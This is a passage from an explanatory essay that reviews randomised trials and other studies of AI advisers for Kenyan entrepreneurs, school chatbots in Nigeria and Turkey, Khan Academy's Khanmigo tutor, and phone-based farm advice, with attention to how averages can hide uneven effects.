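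The researchers randomly gave 322 owners free use of an AI assistant on WhatsApp and gave the other 318 a standard business guide. The assistant ran on GPT-4 and had instructions about Kenyan conditions, so it would suggest borrowing from relatives or a savings group rather than looking for venture capital. It answered most questions with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about any of them.

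Over the next two months, owners reported their sales and profits in four surveys. The researchers combined these figures into one index and found no significant average effect (0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). But owners whose businesses had been in the top half before the trial did about 15% better with the assistant, while those in the bottom half did nearly 10% worse, according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

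There is better evidence that the assistant hurt weaker firms than that it helped stronger ones. Its effect on the index was −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) for weaker firms and 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) for stronger ones, so the true effect on stronger firms could be zero. Owners with the assistant may also have felt some pressure to report good results, but that would make AI look better than it was, so it doesn't easily explain why weaker firms reported losses.

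### How an average can hide opposite effects

Suppose, for example, that 100 shops each make a profit of $100 a month and another 100 each make $300. An AI adviser lowers profits by $10 at every weaker shop and raises them by $10 at every stronger one. The average effect is zero, although the weaker shops lose a tenth of their profit. The Kenyan health trial might have detected a small benefit with more patients, but including more shops here would only make the estimate of the average effect more precise.

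Researchers have to estimate the effect in each half separately, which makes the comparison less certain. If both halves are equally variable, the estimated difference between their effects has twice the margin of error of the overall average, so measuring the difference as precisely takes four times as many people. Researchers who try many ways of dividing their sample will also find some differences by chance. If they test 20 divisions that make no real difference, about one will look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

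Otis and colleagues guarded against this by registering in advance that they would compare results by earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only earlier performance made a significant difference, and it remained significant after a correction for testing all three.

### Similar advice, different choices

In an early version of their paper, Otis and colleagues thought that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. They dropped this explanation after analysing the messages more closely. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar answers. When a program was used to predict from the messages which group an owner belonged to, it did no better than guessing. Usage was also similar, with about 88% of the weaker owners and 84% of the stronger ones using the assistant at least once.

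Stronger and weaker owners differed in which suggestions they followed. Owners received nearly 24 suggestions on average, some generic and others specific to their business. Among weaker owners without AI, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and access to the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners more often made unusual changes. For example, one internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash introduced a detergent that customers wanted.

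Discounts can easily do harm. If a shop buys soap for 80 shillings a bar and sells it for 100 (invented prices), a 10% discount halves its profit on each bar, so it has to sell twice as many bars to make the same total profit.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, concludes that AI makes the user's own judgment more important on open-ended problems. This is plausible, and the health workers in Nigeria were also only slightly better than chance at choosing helpful suggestions. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they randomised access to the assistant, not which advice people followed. Weaker owners may have recognised the better ideas but lacked the money to carry them out. A new trial could give some weaker owners the usual list and others a single recommendation based on their accounts. If poor choices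 caused the losses, the owners given a single recommendation should do better.

### Newer evidence from firms

In most earlier experiments, by contrast, the weakest workers had gained most. In *Equalizer or amplifier?*, Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) describe studies of customer support and professional writing in which AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong performers, and a study of people learning chess in which it widened the gap. They call the evidence "fragmentary and inconclusive". The type of task may explain some of the disagreement, since a call-centre worker can often send the AI's reply unchanged, but a business owner has to choose among two dozen ideas.

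A newer trial, described in *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, covered 515 fast-growing startups. Those given information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest, without wanting to hire more people. The gains were largest at the 90th percentile of revenue and above, so the average may be a poor guide to a typical startup's gain. The pattern resembles the Kenyan one but isn't the same finding, because startups with high revenue at the end of the trial need not have been ahead at the start. The trial also differs in that it tested information about how to use AI, rather than AI's own advice.

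Two comparisons without random assignment point to gains for small or young firms. *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Chinese shopping platform with built-in AI tools. Small sellers that adopted the tools had monthly sales 51.6% higher than similar sellers that didn't, and the smallest had the largest proportional gains. *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers 124,000 American firms. Regular users made about $47,000 more in the first year, but firms at least eight years old gained nothing. Owners who adopt AI may already be more ambitious, or their firms may already be growing faster, so AI may have caused only part of these differences.

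In a randomised trial of 930 businesses in Uganda, researchers matched entrepreneurs with volunteer marketing professionals. Businesses with a mentor had monthly sales 51.7% higher and profits 35.8% higher than the control group, according to *Marketing mentors helped Ugandan small businesses grow in a field experiment* (Nordqvist, 2026). The Ugandan and Kenyan trials involved different owners in different countries, so comparing them doesn't show that people generally give better advice than AI. In Columbia Business School's *AI widening gap between high and low performers*, David Holtz, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, puts the cost of AI advice at a few dollars per owner, while most training programmes cost hundreds. The lower cost wouldn't make up for advice that makes weaker firms poorer. Holtz suggests combining AI with human coaches.

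GPT-4 is now several generations old, and better models may give better advice. Several teams are running trials that could test this. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala, and *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* sets out plans to measure sales and profits. If weaker firms gain as much as stronger ones in these trials, the Kenyan result may have been due to when the study was run or how it was designed.

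### Two experiments in schools

In Benin City, Nigeria, pupils in their first year of senior secondary school practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Teachers guided them through 12 after-school sessions over six weeks. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, randomly chose who could take part. The programme raised scores on the final assessment by 0.31 standard deviations.

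That assessment also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which pupils would probably learn in any programme built around a chatbot. In English alone, the main outcome, the gain was 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move a pupil in the middle of the group ahead of about 59% of it, which is a good result for six weeks. San Martin and Sajid (2025), in a World Bank review of *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, reproduced all the paper's results from its data and code. This is good evidence that the calculations are right, but not that the programme would work elsewhere.

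Press coverage made the gain sound larger. Jaiyeola, in *AI seen reducing students’ two-year work to six weeks*, reports that it was equivalent to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. If that comparison uses the overall gain of 0.31 standard deviations, a normal school year adds only about 0.16 to 0.21. The gain therefore equals so many years of schooling in large part because pupils usually learn little in a year.

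*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. During maths lessons, pupils practised problems and then took a test without help. One group practised with only their notes and textbook. A second also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and a third had a version that used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

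The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. But on the test, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. For example, if pupils with only books scored 30 out of 100 in both practice and the test, those with the plain chatbot would score 44 in practice and 25 on the test. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The hints largely prevented the loss, a much smaller benefit than the 127% improvement in practice would suggest.

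| | Nigeria | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | English | Maths |
| Sessions | 12 after school, over six weeks | Four of 90 minutes, in class |
| Comparison group | Pupils outside the programme | Pupils practising with books and notes |
| Test | English, digital skills and AI | The maths they had practised |
| Result | 0.31 standard deviations higher, 0.23 in English | 17% lower with the plain chatbot, little or no loss with hints |

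The results are compatible because the comparison groups differed. The Turkish pupils all spent the same time practising, so the study isolated the effect of the chatbot. In Nigeria the chatbot came with extra hours of English and a teacher's guidance, and either could have produced part of the gain. A chatbot might be worse than a textbook for the same hour of practice and still be much better than no extra practice. Giving another group of Nigerian pupils the same after-school sessions without AI would show how much the chatbot contributed. Both studies were short, so neither can show what happens to pupils who use a chatbot for years.

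### Khanmigo

In both experiments, the school set aside time for pupils to use the chatbot. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, mostly let pupils decide whether to use Khanmigo, the AI tutor it released in 2023. That year Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, said in a TED talk that AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen", as Pedley-Smith (2026) recalls in *Lessons from Khanmigo*. Khan gave no date for this change and no measure of learning to judge it by.

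In April 2026 Khan told the education news site Chalkbeat that "for a lot of students, it was a non-event" because they didn't use Khanmigo much. In the interview, which appears in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for pupils to ask for help, and said that some would ask but most wouldn't.

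Some commentators took this as the end of AI tutoring. Meyer declared Khanmigo dead in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*. Khan replied in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he had meant only the first version and didn't believe AI tutoring had failed. Khan's original remark was mainly about take-up, so it doesn't show that Khanmigo is useless to pupils who use it. But low take-up reduces the average benefit of offering the tutor, as it did with the hypothetical blood-pressure adviser.

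The new version asks pupils to explain their reasoning instead of waiting for them to ask questions. This addresses the problem Khan described, but it still needs to be tested. According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, the new version was scheduled for release to partner school districts in summer 2026. As evidence that the organisation's approach works, Khan cites improved state maths results among pupils in Newark, New Jersey, who used Khan Academy. Those results concern the whole learning platform, so they can't show what the AI tutor adds.

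### Farm advice by phone

Farming advice has to reach people who may not read well or own a smartphone. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five prototypes in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The Gates Foundation funded them through the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) initiative. In a typical case, a bean farmer calls and asks in Swahili when to plant. Software turns her speech into text, translates it into English, and looks up the weather forecast and the planting advice for beans. A language model writes an answer, which she hears in Swahili five to eight seconds after her question.

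Satisfaction was high in a survey of more than 800 farmers. The prototypes' net promoter scores averaged 60, compared with 46 for digital farming services worldwide. This score is the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending a service at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or less. But a third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less education were more likely to say so. Respondents were far more likely than small farmers generally to have a university or other higher qualification (30% did), so difficulty understanding the information is probably more common than the survey suggests.

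Even farmers who understand the advice can't always follow it. Half of the farmers who had not followed it said they lacked money or couldn't get the supplies. The fishermen in Jensen's phone study, by contrast, already had the boats they needed to act on better prices.

The survey did not measure harvests or income, and in January 2026 the project's partners were still preparing studies that would. Satisfaction is a poor substitute, because the Nigerian health workers also thought AI had helped them even though the doctors saw little improvement. Before-and-after figures with no comparison group are not much better. MAIA's *AI business coaching*, a page by the provider of an AI coach, reports such a figure for surveyed Colombian coffee farmers, whose rate of formal business registration rose from 2% to 17%.

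A good farm trial would randomise whole villages. Collis and colleagues found that farmers often pass on what they learn, so a comparison between neighbours could miss a benefit they shared.
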